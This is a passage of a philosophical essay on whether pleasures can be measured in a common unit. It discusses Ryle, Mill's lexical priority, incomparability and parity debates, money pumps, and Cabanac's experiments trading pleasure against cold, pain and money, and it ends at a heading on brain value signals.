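The philosopher Gilbert Ryle revived part of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He describes a golfer absorbed in his game. The golfer has occasional flutters and glows of excitement, but if asked whether he enjoyed the stretches between them, he would say he enjoyed the whole game. At no point did he want an interruption or have to make himself concentrate. Similarly, for Ryle, a man who enjoys digging is digging wholeheartedly, wanting to dig and not wanting to do anything else, rather than digging and also having a pleasant feeling.

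Ryle allows that there are thrills and glows of pleasure, but says one can ask whether a person enjoyed those too. For example, someone may be so delighted by a joke that the tickled feeling is uncomfortable. In *Ancient and Contemporary Philosophical Conceptions of Pleasure*, Wolfsdorf reports two more of Ryle's reasons for separating enjoyment from sensation. The first is that one can sensibly ask whether a tingle is like an electric shock, but not whether an enjoyment is. The second is that a person can study a sensation closely while it lasts, but her enjoyment of an activity stops if she turns her attention from the activity to the enjoyment.

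If Ryle is right, Edgeworth's instrument would have nothing to record during most of the golfer's round. The runner's absorbed morning would also be a clear case of enjoyment, even though she hardly noticed feeling anything.

The standard objection is that people can be absorbed in things they hate. Goldstein (1979), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*, imagines a canoeist in very dangerous water who is terrified but gives the canoe his whole attention. Ryle admitted that attention was not enough, since alarming and disgusting things also capture it. His account of digging answers the objection better because it includes wanting to do the thing and nothing else, and the canoeist presumably wants to be on the bank. But then the theory relies heavily on wanting, which moves it towards Heathwood's view that different pleasures share a response. Wanting also comes in degrees, since one golfer would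 stop for a phone call while another would play on through rain. So Ryle removes the feeling that Edgeworth hoped to measure but leaves wanting, which people might rank.

Goldstein also doubts that attention is any part of enjoyment. Nobody can enjoy music while wholly unaware of it, but awareness may just be how the music comes to please a listener. Similarly, a persistent noise can't normally give someone a headache unless she is aware of it, and no one concludes from this that a headache is a form of attention.

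According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), philosophers soon rejected Ryle's claim that pleasure is only a disposition to behave in certain ways, but the idea that it is a form of attention or interest lasted longer. Justin Gosling later complained that the whole discussion had neglected moods and positive emotions, which are hard to explain if feelings belong to activities. A woman who is cheerful all day is cheerful while she washes up, but her cheerfulness is not part of washing up. Good news can also make someone feel good while she does something unrelated. Terence Penelhum, whose distinction Wolfsdorf describes, separated enjoying something from being pleased that something is so. Someone stops enjoying an ice cream when she finishes it, but someone who is pleased that she won at chess may still feel pleased while doing something else.

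### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill kept Bentham's doctrine that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he added that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To compare the quality of two pleasures, he relied on the preferences of people who know both. One pleasure is higher in quality if nearly all of them prefer it, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation, and would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". Mill ranked the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling above those of mere sensation.

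Strohl imagines that he enjoys a hot dog a third as much as a ballet. On Bentham's theory, if he wants only a pleasant evening and can eat four hot dogs, he should trade his ballet ticket for them. Strohl finds this bizarre, because he might prefer the pleasure of the ballet, purely as a pleasure, to that of any number of hot dogs.

The formal name for the strictest version of this is lexical priority, because dictionaries order words by the first letter and look at the second only to break ties. Write (b, h) for a package of b ballets and h hot dogs. More ballets are always better, and hot dogs count only when the ballets are equal. So:

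(0, 3) < (0, 1000) < (1, 0) < (1, 1) < (2, 0)

The order is complete, since one of any two different packages is always better, and it contains no circles. But no single scale on which pleasures add up can produce it. Give each ballet the value B and each hot dog the value H. If H is above zero, however small, enough hot dogs will exceed the value of one ballet. With H at 1, it takes four hot dogs if B is 3, and a million and one if B is a million. If H is zero, hot dogs can't break a tie between packages with equal numbers of ballets, so (1, 1) is no better than (1, 0).

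Numbers can still represent the order in this example. If b ballets and h hot dogs score b + h/(h + 1), a thousand hot dogs score about 0.999 and one ballet scores 1. But these scores are only ordinal, so the gaps between them don't measure differences in pleasure. The first hot dog adds a half and the second adds a sixth, although by assumption both are equally pleasant.

Even that fails if ballet comes in continuous amounts, so that a longer performance always counts as more, however slight the difference. For any length t, the package of t with one hot dog needs a higher number than t alone, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different lengths can't overlap, because every package with a longer performance ranks above every package with a shorter one. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction. But there are more lengths than fractions, so single real numbers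 can't represent this order, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Representing it takes two numbers for each package, compared one after the other.

This shows how much Kahneman and colleagues' theorem depends on its technical assumption of continuity. A lexical ranking of experiences can satisfy their three conditions on totals, but it rules out the trade-off they use to derive a unit, because no amount of extra time at the lower pleasure makes up for losing the higher one.

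People's pleasures may not have this structure. Strict lexical priority implies that a ballet lover should give up every hot dog of his life for one more second of ballet, and few would. It is more believable that some amount of ballet, say a whole performance, outweighs any number of hot dogs. This weaker claim still rules out a scale on which every hot dog adds the same amount. But if each hot dog adds half as much value as the one before, the total never reaches twice the value of the first, so ordinary numbers can represent the preference.

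Mill's wording requires less than lexical priority. If people can enjoy at most 500 hot dogs, a ballet worth 501 of them would pass his test. The test also doesn't reliably isolate pleasure. It excludes preferences based on moral obligation, but a judge might prefer the ballet because she wants to be a cultivated person, or to have seen that dancer before he retires.

One can avoid Rachels's circle of ever longer and milder pains by accepting a lexical break, on which headaches never add up to agony, however long they last. But then somewhere in the series there must be a pain that no duration of a very slightly milder pain could outweigh, which is hard to believe when neighbouring pains are almost indistinguishable.

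### What emotions are about

Grief and pride are about something, which raises a problem that eating hot dogs doesn't. A proud mother takes her daughter's exam result to be an achievement, an amused man finds something funny, a widow grieves because she has lost her husband, and someone is relieved because a danger has passed. How proud it makes sense to be depends on the size of the achievement, while how amused depends on how funny the joke was, so the two feelings are measured against different things. If someone asks the mother whether she was more proud of the result than amused by a joke at dinner, she may reasonably say that no level of funniness corresponds to the size of an achievement.

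The argument is right about achievements and jokes, but pleasantness is a property of the feeling. Massin notes in *On pleasures* that a joke is amusing but the amusement it produces is not, since we don't laugh a second time at our own amusement. The mother might get more pleasure from a silly pun than from a solid exam result, without thinking the pun more important. Goldstein defends the view, which he attributes to Aristotle, Spinoza and others, that pride and delight are modes of pleasure and that fear and misery are modes of unpleasantness. If so, emotions can each judge something different and still share a dimension, just as a rent bill and a restaurant bill are for different things but are both in pounds.

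The argument is stronger against using pleasantness to decide what a person should want. A widow may find her grief extremely unpleasant and still refuse a pill that would end it, because she thinks grief is the right response to her husband's death. Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, remarks that a man whose wife dies through someone's negligence suffers a loss unless he could get her back, or have someone with the same attributes, memories and attitudes. An equal quantity of pleasure from another source would not make up for the loss.

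Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) bases a theory of value on the many ways people value things, such as loving, respecting, admiring and honouring. *Making Sense of Value* (Piper, 1996) sets out and criticises the theory. For Anderson, to say that something is valuable is to say that it makes sense for someone to value it. Each way of valuing has its own standards for feeling, thought and conduct. Parents who love their children are proud when the children do well, alarmed when they are in danger, and ready to rescue them. Parents who felt the pride but were indifferent to the danger would not love their children. It can also make sense to cherish an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it, and to stop cherishing it if the friend becomes an enemy, though the bracelet is no uglier than before.

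Anderson concludes that if goods are not commensurable, it makes no sense to maximise their values. In Chang's summary, she also thinks that some goods have a higher status than others and that it is a mistake to compare goods of different status, such as friendship and money. On this view, a daughter sitting at her parent's bedside would misunderstand the purpose of being there if she worked out how many pleasant dinners the hour was worth.

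Piper objects to Anderson's further claim that a person values something only if she expresses this in ways that her society recognises. Her counterexample comes from a television commercial. Over a candlelit dinner, a man gives a woman a jewel box that looks made for a ring, but it contains a ceramic clown pin. He has expressed himself badly, or in a way nobody else understands, but he may still love her. Piper's objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine Anderson's view that there are different kinds of valuing attitudes.

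The ban on comparison is more doubtful. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. She asks whether being a friend requires one to refuse and, separately, whether the friendship and the money are comparable. Even if friendship requires refusal, the two may still be comparable, since someone might refuse because she thinks the friendship is worth far more. Cass Sunstein, in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, similarly distinguishes the claim that human values are plural from the claim that no single metric measures human goods.

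Anderson's theory is also compatible with a perfect scale of valence. People could value friends, bracelets and children in many different ways even if every feeling involved had an exact degree of pleasantness.

### Counting the dimensions of emotion

In *The World of Emotions Is Not Two-Dimensional* (2007), Johnny Fontaine, Klaus Scherer and colleagues studied how many ways emotions differ by comparing 24 emotion words, such as "pride", "anger" and "disappointment". Speakers of English, French and Dutch rated how likely each of 144 features was when someone used a given word to describe an experience. The features covered how a person judges the situation, bodily changes, expressions, urges to act, and feelings. The researchers then looked for the fewest dimensions that would capture most of the differences between the words.

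Describing the emotions required four dimensions. The largest was evaluation or pleasantness, followed by power or control, then arousal, then unpredictability. Two dimensions were too few to separate emotions such as anger and fear. Both are unpleasant and agitated, but an angry person typically feels more powerful than a frightened one. The result doesn't support the view that valence doesn't exist, because valence, or pleasantness, was the largest dimension. The participants were judging what words mean, however, so the study shows only that pleasantness organises people's concepts of emotion, not that it organises what they feel.

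Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner studied feeling more directly in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), the source of the larger count that Lin and colleagues tried to explain. More than 800 people watched short videos of births, spiders, sunsets, accidents and other subjects. Some described their reactions in their own words, some chose from 34 emotion categories, and others rated the videos on 14 scales that included valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner found 27 distinct patterns of response that recurred across separate sets of viewers, including amusement, awe, nostalgia and relief. The boundaries between these categories were gradual, with videos running by small steps from anxiety to fear, for example, and from fear to horror.

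The categories predicted the ratings on the scales better than the other way round. A researcher who knows that a clip produced mostly awe with a little fear can estimate well how pleasant people found it, but she can't infer the awe from the pleasantness. A valence rating loses most of the detail, as it did with Walle and Dukes's photographs, but viewers could still give one. The clips lasted only a few seconds, so we can't learn much from them about a morning's work or an evening with friends.

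Massin explains how pleasantness could still be one property even if there are 27 kinds of feeling, or 2,000. He argues that pleasures might have different qualities of pleasantness and all be pleasant, so long as those qualities fall under one general property, as red and blue fall under colour. But the comparison with colour should also worry anyone who wants a scale, because red is not more coloured than blue, which shows that things can share a general property without being ranked by it.

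### Whether a difference in kind prevents comparison

Chang argues that a difference in kind isn't enough to make two things incomparable. Her argument is general, but it counts against people who hold that pleasures differ in kind and, as they often do, conclude that pleasures can't be compared. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo were incomparable in creativity because musical and visual creativity are so different. Then Mozart would also be incomparable with Talentlessi, a very bad painter who has the same sort of creativity as Michelangelo but much less of it. But Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi. The difference between music and painting therefore can't be enough to make comparison impossible, even if Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to compare.

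The same argument applies to feelings. Someone's best evening with her friends was more pleasant than a lukewarm shower, and people can say so without hesitation even though the two pleasures have very different sources. Anyone who claims that the evening can't be compared with the best swim of her life therefore needs a better reason than that talking and swimming are different activities.

Chang then tries to show that the hard cases are comparable too. She imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, running from one just above Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with the first. If he is comparable with one painter in the series, a tiny improvement surely can't make him incomparable with the next. So he is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. In the same way, one could improve the shower by small steps until it became the most delicious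 swim imaginable.

This second argument is less secure. It has the same form as the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Comparability might likewise fade gradually along the series without ending at any particular painter. A defender of Aristotle could accept that the great evening beats the lukewarm shower and still doubt that there is any fact about how the evening compares with the great swim.

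Reducing everything to one value would not remove that doubt. Chang takes Mill's point that even if pleasure is the only value, it has qualities as well as quantities. So two pleasures could fail to be equally pleasant even though neither is more pleasant than the other.

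## The case for comparison without a common unit

Someone can doubt that pleasures come in units and still think people can compare them. On this middle view, people rank activities in a stated respect, or weigh them case by case, without a unit that converts an hour of one into minutes of another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Henry Richardson distinguishes two claims. The stronger is that the options in every conflict can be ranked by the same value. The weaker is that the options in each conflict can be ranked by some value, perhaps a different one each time. A woman might choose the cinema over a run on Saturday because she will enjoy it more, and on Sunday visit a friend in hospital instead of finishing a report because loyalty matters more there. She has ranked her options on both days without needing an exchange rate between enjoyment and loyalty.

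Some defenders of comparison without a common unit appeal to regret. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of a thrilling job in a city far from one's friends. If exciting work can't replace friendship, anyone who takes the job loses something it doesn't make up for, even if taking it was the better choice. That would be odd if work and friends supplied different amounts of the same thing. But the philosopher James Griffin noticed that people can feel such a loss in much simpler cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who picks two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate even though she prefers the vanilla. So missing what one gave up shows that the options were different, but they may still have a common measure.

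### The small-improvement argument

A better argument for the middle view starts from close comparisons. Suppose the woman spends an afternoon absorbed in her work and the evening with friends, and then wonders which she enjoyed more. She remembers both well and isn't inclined to put either ahead. Now imagine the same evening with a slightly better dessert. She may judge that:

1. Neither the afternoon nor the evening was more enjoyable than the other.
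2. The evening with the better dessert would have been more enjoyable than the actual evening.
3. The evening with the better dessert would still not have been more enjoyable than the afternoon.

If the afternoon and the evening had been equally enjoyable, anything more enjoyable than the evening would also have been more enjoyable than the afternoon. The improved evening would have been more enjoyable than the actual one but not more enjoyable than the afternoon. So the afternoon and the evening weren't equally enjoyable, and neither was better.

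No single score for each activity can reproduce these judgments, because if neither score is higher, they are equal, and raising one by any amount puts it ahead. Raz made the argument well known with a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, but a version about preferences goes back at least to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published it and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

A simple model shows how all three judgments could be true. Suppose enjoyment has two ingredients, absorption and warmth, and neither has an exact correct weight. Any weight for absorption between 40% and 60% is acceptable, and warmth gets the rest.

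| | Absorption | Warmth | Score with absorption at 40% | Score with absorption at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon of work | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Evening with friends | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Evening with better dessert | 2 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

The better dessert raises the evening's score on every acceptable weighting, so the improved evening is better than the actual one. But the improved evening beats the afternoon on only some of those weightings. A big enough improvement would make it better on all of them. For example, an evening with a warmth of 12 would beat the afternoon by 6.0 to 5.6 even with absorption weighted at 60%. The model requires each ingredient to have a measurable amount, which may not be true of feelings.

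Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, are suspicious of how easily the small-improvement argument works. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would then have made one CV better. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl suggest that people often use "equally good" coarsely, and switch to a finer standard once someone points to a small difference. By the coarse standard, the afternoon and the evening are equal with or without the dessert. If the woman uses a standard fine enough for the dessert to count, she loses her grounds for saying that neither the afternoon nor the evening was better.

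She might well reply that she still can't rank either above the other, however fine the standard. But she can be unable to rank them without judging that neither is better. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* describes people in such cases as feeling reluctant to accept that one option is better, that it is worse, or that the two are equal, rather than convinced that all three claims are false. Philosophers have explained this reluctance in four ways.

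### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Raz takes the judgments at face value. On his view, it isn't true that the afternoon was better, that the evening was better or that they were equal, so they are incomparable. If the woman has to choose between another such afternoon and another such evening, and only enjoyment matters, whether she can justify her choice depends on the standard it must meet. If an option must be at least as good as every alternative, she can't justify either. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that an option not be worse than any other, so she may choose either. Raz also thinks either choice is justified, because she has reasons for both.

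Raz holds that some relationships depend on a belief in incomparability. People offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month are usually indignant, and he thinks this partly expresses a judgment that companionship and money can't be compared. He denies that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz's argument also has little bearing on enjoyment. A convention against trading time with friends for overtime pay may govern how a person spends her evening, but it can't determine whether she enjoyed the evening more than her work.

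Chang thinks that the afternoon and the evening are on a par, which is a fourth way of being comparable. *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang 1997) argues that any two bearers of value can be compared. Wlodek Rabinowicz has defined parity more exactly. One thing is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. Applied to the table, this means that any weight from 40% to 60% is reasonable and no single one is correct.

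On Chang's account, the woman may choose either option, but her choice can affect what she ought to do next. Chang separates reasons that come from the facts from reasons that we create by an act of will. When reasons of the first kind don't settle a choice between two options on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so create a reason to stay with it. Chang thinks that if the options were incomparable, no choice between them could be objectively rational.

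John Broome attributes the reluctance to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. "More enjoyable" may be vague in the same way. Broome holds one option fixed and lines up versions of the other from worst to best. If the afternoon is fixed, dull evenings are clearly worse and wonderful ones clearly better, but for a range of evenings in between, it is neither true nor false that the evening is better. The actual evening and the one with the better dessert would both fall in that range. If so, it may also be indeterminate whether the woman should choose the afternoon or the evening.

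Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relies on the principle that if it is false that y is heavier than x, and not false that x is heavier than y, then x is heavier than y. Dorr and colleagues agree that nothing is incomparable, but they give a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, so by Broome's principle the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Then only some of the crown would be part of the statue, which is plainly false. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also casts doubt on Broome's argument. The vagueness explanation can still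 be defended without it, because everyone already accepts that many words are vague, and explaining the cases by vagueness alone is simpler than adding a new relation.

The last possibility is that one experience was more enjoyable, or they were equally enjoyable, and the woman doesn't know which. She may then not know enough to justify a choice, and it would make sense for her to find out more, perhaps by paying closer attention next time. Chang's example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea counts against this explanation. Someone who has just tasted both seems to know everything relevant, and she has authority over which tastes better to her, yet she may still be unable to rank them. But an afternoon and an evening are harder to compare than two sips, because nobody can hold several hours of feeling in mind at once. Ignorance is therefore a more plausible explanation for whole episodes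 than for tastes.

People's choices won't easily show which explanation is right. If the afternoon and evening were exactly equally enjoyable and the woman cared only about enjoyment, the better dessert should make her choose the evening every time. If she still wavers, exact equality looks unlikely, but one would expect wavering under all four accounts.

### Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl against incomparability

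Dorr and colleagues defend a principle that they call Comparability. It applies to "good", "healthy", "enjoyable" and every other word that allows "more" and "less":

*Take two things, each of which is at least as F as itself. At least one of the two is then at least as F as the other.*

The opening condition excludes cases like the blueness of the number five. The principle also rules out parity, since when two things are on a par, neither is better than the other and they are not equal.

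Some of their evidence for Comparability comes from ordinary inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, people conclude at once that Kyle's is better. That inference would fail if the papers could be incomparable or on a par, because then neither would be as good as the other. People make the same inference about how much fun two people had or how beautifully they danced. Anyone who rejects Comparability has to explain why such a natural inference is a mistake.

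A second set of arguments uses Strong Monotonicity, the general principle that if x is F and y is not, then x is more F than y. If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. Dorr and colleagues add the same condition as before, that x and y are each at least as F as themselves.

Strong Monotonicity creates a difficulty for incomparability. Suppose an evening with friends fell just short of being enjoyable, and a better dessert would have made it enjoyable. Suppose also that an afternoon of work is incomparable with both versions of the evening. If the afternoon was enjoyable, the principle implies that it was more enjoyable than the evening with the ordinary dessert. If it wasn't, the principle implies that it was less enjoyable than the evening with the better dessert. Either way, the afternoon is comparable with one of the evenings, which contradicts the supposition.

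The afternoon and the evening were hard to rank because they were good in different ways. Activities near the line between enjoyable and unenjoyable also differ in those ways, so it would be odd if incomparability never crossed that line. The same reasoning applies to "very enjoyable" and "extremely enjoyable", so incomparability would have to stop at those lines too. Dorr and colleagues conclude that a believer in incomparability is better off rejecting Strong Monotonicity, but they think this is also very hard to accept, because it seems obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

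In *In defense of value incomparability*, Carlson and Risberg (2025) reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity, which they state for value as the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. They argue only that incomparability is possible, not that any particular pair of things is incomparable. Even if they fully answered these arguments, the inference about Taylor's and Kyle's papers would still need explaining.

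Dorr and colleagues defend Strong Monotonicity against the objection that people hear "not happy" as "rather unhappy". On that reading, a happy person is obviously happier than one who is "not happy". They answer that the inference survives when this reading is ruled out. If Cassidy is happy and Riley is neither happy nor unhappy, Cassidy still seems happier than Riley. This is a good answer, and it makes the principle hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

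Dorr and colleagues explain the small-improvement argument by saying that people use "not" loosely when a word is vague. Someone may say that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either, meaning only that he isn't definitely one or the other. Similarly, when the woman says that neither the afternoon nor the evening was more enjoyable, she may mean that neither was definitely more enjoyable. Chang objects that hard comparisons feel different from vagueness. Two people who disagree about whether a borderline man is bald can settle it by arbitrarily picking an answer, but two people who disagree about which career is better would still have a real question to resolve. Dorr and colleagues reply that whether a career is good at all can be borderline, and that people can't settle this by arbitrarily picking an answer either.

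In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against incomparability without relying on how people talk. Their example uses the lives of an artist and a banker, but the argument also works with afternoons and evenings. Suppose a coin toss will decide what Ana and Ben do, and that the afternoon of work is incomparable with both versions of the evening.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
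| Plan 1 | Ana works, Ben has the evening | Ana has the evening, Ben works |
| Plan 2 | Both have the improved evening | Both work |

Under either plan, each of them has an even chance of work and of an evening, but the evening is better in Plan 2. So Plan 2 gives each of them a better prospect and seems better overall. Yet neither outcome of Plan 2 is better than either outcome of Plan 1, and it is hard to see how a plan could be better if none of its possible outcomes is better.

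Tarsney and colleagues think believers in incomparability should give up that last thought. The weights in the earlier table show why this is reasonable. When the two people's scores are added together, both outcomes of Plan 1 total 10.0 on either weighting. With absorption at 40%, Plan 2 gives 11.8 for heads and 8.8 for tails, an average of 10.3. With absorption at 60%, it gives 9.2 and 11.2, an average of 10.2. Plan 2 has the higher average on both weightings, although neither of its outcomes beats Plan 1 on both. The argument is therefore much less damaging to someone who treats incomparability as disagreement among acceptable weightings than to someone who thinks a plan can be better only through a better outcome.

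Even if Dorr and colleagues are right that every two enjoyable experiences can be ranked, being able to rank them doesn't give us a common unit, just as the complete ranking of ballets and hot dogs didn't.

### Money pumps

A common objection to leaving options unranked is that it allows a person to trade her way into a loss. Suppose the woman has a plan for Saturday, the evening with the better dessert, and that she can't rank either version of the evening against an afternoon of work. A friend offers her three trades:

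1. She swaps the improved evening for the afternoon of work. Neither is better, so she may.
2. She swaps the afternoon for the ordinary evening. Neither is better, so again she may.
3. She pays £2 to replace the ordinary evening with the improved one, which she definitely prefers by more than £2.

She now has the plan she started with and £2 less. If the friend repeats the offers ten times, she loses £20. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. If she had ranked all three options, she would have refused at least one of the trades, or needed payment to accept it.

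The objection is weaker than it first looks, because she is permitted but not required to make the first two trades. Someone with circular preferences is worse off, since she prefers each new option to the last and so has a reason to keep paying. Still, if each trade is justified, we need to explain how a series of them can end in a pointless loss.

The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the merits of some options depend on sticking with them. A person who keeps switching between law and music has no real career in either, so the reasons for each career are also reasons not to keep switching. This answer works for careers and perhaps for friendships, but not for Saturday's plans, which someone could change several times on Monday without making them any worse.

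Broome's reply applies to the Saturday case. When the woman chose the afternoon over the improved evening, she also chose it over anything worse than that evening, including the ordinary one. She should therefore refuse the second trade unless she is willing to disown her first choice. If she has truly changed her mind, she can end up worse off than she might have been without being irrational, as long as she doesn't endorse both choices at once. Chang reaches a similar result by arguing that the woman created a reason to keep the afternoon when she committed herself to it.

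*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that it is a mistake to let the past matter in this way. Suppose the woman gave up the improved evening for the ordinary afternoon, and now has to choose between that afternoon and the ordinary evening. To avoid a loss, she should keep the afternoon. If she had instead given up an improved afternoon for the ordinary evening, she should keep the evening. Her options are now the same in both cases, so if only their value matters, it can't favour the afternoon in one case and the evening in the other. Letting the rejected option decide would be the sunk-cost fallacy, because she can no longer have that option. The paper concludes that a person can pump herself for money without being any less rational.

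Someone who foresees all the trades in a money pump could decide on Monday never to take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule would save her money without requiring her to rank the afternoon against the evening. It depends on her earlier choices, but she would follow it to carry out a plan for the whole week, not to recover what she has lost. So the money pump gives her a reason to plan, but it doesn't show that she needs a common unit.

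### What cannot be added up

Chang points out that without a cardinal scale, the woman can no longer say that dinner was twice as good as her run, or that dinner beat the run by more than the run beat the washing-up. Chang adds that methods which choose by maximising a unit of value, such as cost-benefit analysis, can only be rough guides without such a scale.

A ranking of single hours is enough to compare some whole days. Suppose someone ranks four hours of her week, from best to worst, as dinner, a run, a meeting and a dental appointment. If the hours don't affect one another, a day with the dinner and the meeting is better than a day with the run and the dental appointment, because the dinner is better than the run and the meeting is better than the dental appointment. But the ranking isn't enough to compare a day with the dinner and the dental appointment to a day with the run and the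 meeting. That comparison depends on whether the dinner beats the run by more than the meeting beats the dental appointment, and the ranking gives only their order.

Without a unit, the trade-offs between intensity and time that Kahneman and colleagues used to build their scale are also in doubt. Parfit thought that when one ordeal is long and another is intense, there may be no precise truth about which pain is worse, or by how much. The woman might be sure that an hour of dinner was worth more than an hour and a half of running and less than three hours of it. For runs between those lengths, she might judge neither the dinner nor the run to be better. Adding a minute to the run wouldn't change her mind, just as the dessert didn't.

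Chang allows that values might be measurable by an imprecise unit of this kind, which gives a range instead of a number. But adding these ranges produces a wider one. Suppose the dinner is worth between 1.5 and 3 hours of running, and an hour at a sick parent's bedside takes away between 1 and 4. The total is then between −2.5 and +2, so it is unclear whether the day was pleasant on balance.

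## Whether choices and brain activity show a common currency

People choose between dinners and runs every day, whether or not they can say how the two compare. In *The Behavioural Final Common Path* (1975), David McFarland and Richard Sibly, who studied animal behaviour, argued that such choices need some common term. An animal has only one body, so it can't drink at the river while it hides in its burrow. Because thirst and fear compete for the same muscles, they concluded that there must be a mechanism for trading motives off, at a point where all of them converge. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* explains that time spent on one goal is also lost to the others, so the benefits an animal gives up count against the goal it pursues.

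An animal could choose between actions by following a fixed order, such as fleeing before drinking and drinking before eating, without measuring the value of each. But a fixed order can't explain trades that depend on amounts, and animals do seem to make such trades. *Pleasure the common currency* (Cabanac, 1992) describes rats that had ordinary food in a warm shelter and could run 16 metres through air at −15°C to reach something tastier. For very tasty food, they went back repeatedly and took as much as half of the day's nutrients in the cold. For less tasty food, they went only once or twice and left sooner.

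Even trades like these don't require a single currency, because the rates at which someone trades one thing for another may be inconsistent. Suppose a woman will give up at most two minutes of warmth for a minute of rest, and at most three minutes of music for a minute of warmth. If she values all three in one unit, she should be willing to give up six minutes of music for a minute of rest. If she will give up only four, no single set of values fits all her trades.

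*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) argues, among other things, that keeping a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods would be cumbersome. Ten goods make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. With a common currency, the brain needs only one value for each of the hundred goods, and when one food goes bad it has to revise one value instead of 99 rates. This is a reason to expect a common currency, but evolution does not always produce the simplest design, so experiments have to establish whether people have one.

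### Trading pleasure against cold and pain

Cabanac thought the currency was pleasure. That claim is empty if the only sign that an option gives more pleasure is that someone chose it, so he had people rate their pleasure in some sessions and make choices in others.

In one experiment, people in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked on a treadmill in a climate chamber, under combinations of five slopes, from level to 24%, and five temperatures, from 5 to 25°C. They rated separately how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the exercise were, and the experimenters added the two ratings. Later the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. The walkers chose combinations with pleasant totals. At 10°C, one walker chose a slope of 23.5%, and on a level treadmill the same person chose 26°C. Cabanac takes the match between ratings and choices as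 a sign that pleasure guides people towards what their bodies need. But walking uphill warms the body, so someone who was simply keeping their temperature steady would have made the same choices. Body temperature could therefore drive both the ratings and the choices.

Money and pain have no such physical link. In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten men to sit against a wall with no seat under them. Their thighs began to hurt after about 15 seconds on average, and their pain ratings then rose at a constant rate. The pay varied between sessions from 0.2 to about 7.8 French francs per 20 seconds, with each rate two and a half times the one below it. Endurance rose with the logarithm of the pay, so each increase in the rate added about the same extra time, though the smallest increase was 0.3 francs and the largest about 4.7.

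The men traded pain against money in an orderly way, but that doesn't show that they were comparing pain with pleasure. Cabanac assumed that each man stopped when the pain outweighed the pleasure of the money he expected, but the men rated only the pain.

His video-game experiment comes closer to a test. Twelve people played a game for an hour in one session and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another session, they sat in a chamber that cooled from 25 to 7°C over an hour and rated their displeasure. In a third, they played in the cooling chamber and could leave whenever they liked. Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when their rated displeasure from the cold cancelled out their rated pleasure from the game. The predicted and actual times correlated at 0.977, and people stayed about five minutes longer than predicted.

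The prediction depends on the two sets of ratings having the same unit. Suppose a woman rates the game at +6 throughout, and rates the cold at −3 after 25 minutes and −6 after 40. Adding the ratings predicts that she will leave at 40 minutes. If a point of cold mattered twice as much to her as a point of fun, she would leave at 25. People left close to the predicted time, which is some evidence that pleasure and displeasure can share a unit. Joining two scales, as Kahneman and colleagues did, had not settled whether they can.

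But a simpler explanation is that people left when the cold became bad enough, whatever they thought of the game. Those who minded the cold early would then have left early, and their ratings would also have cancelled early, so the correlation would be high even if nobody weighed the cold against the game. A better experiment would give the same person a dull game on one day and an exciting one on another, in the same cold, and check whether she stayed longer by the predicted amount. Cabanac thinks people stayed the extra five minutes because they needed time for the cold to become clearly worse than the game was good. But an absorbing game might also make the cold less noticeable, in which case ratings from separate sessions don't simply add up.

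An anonymous referee objected that people diet, sit through unpleasant courses and make sacrifices for their relatives. Cabanac replied that these are conflicts of motives like the others, in which people accept displeasure for a greater pleasure. He may be right, but nobody had measured the greater pleasure. People also have to choose by the pleasure they expect, which may differ from what they later feel.

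### Value signals in the brain

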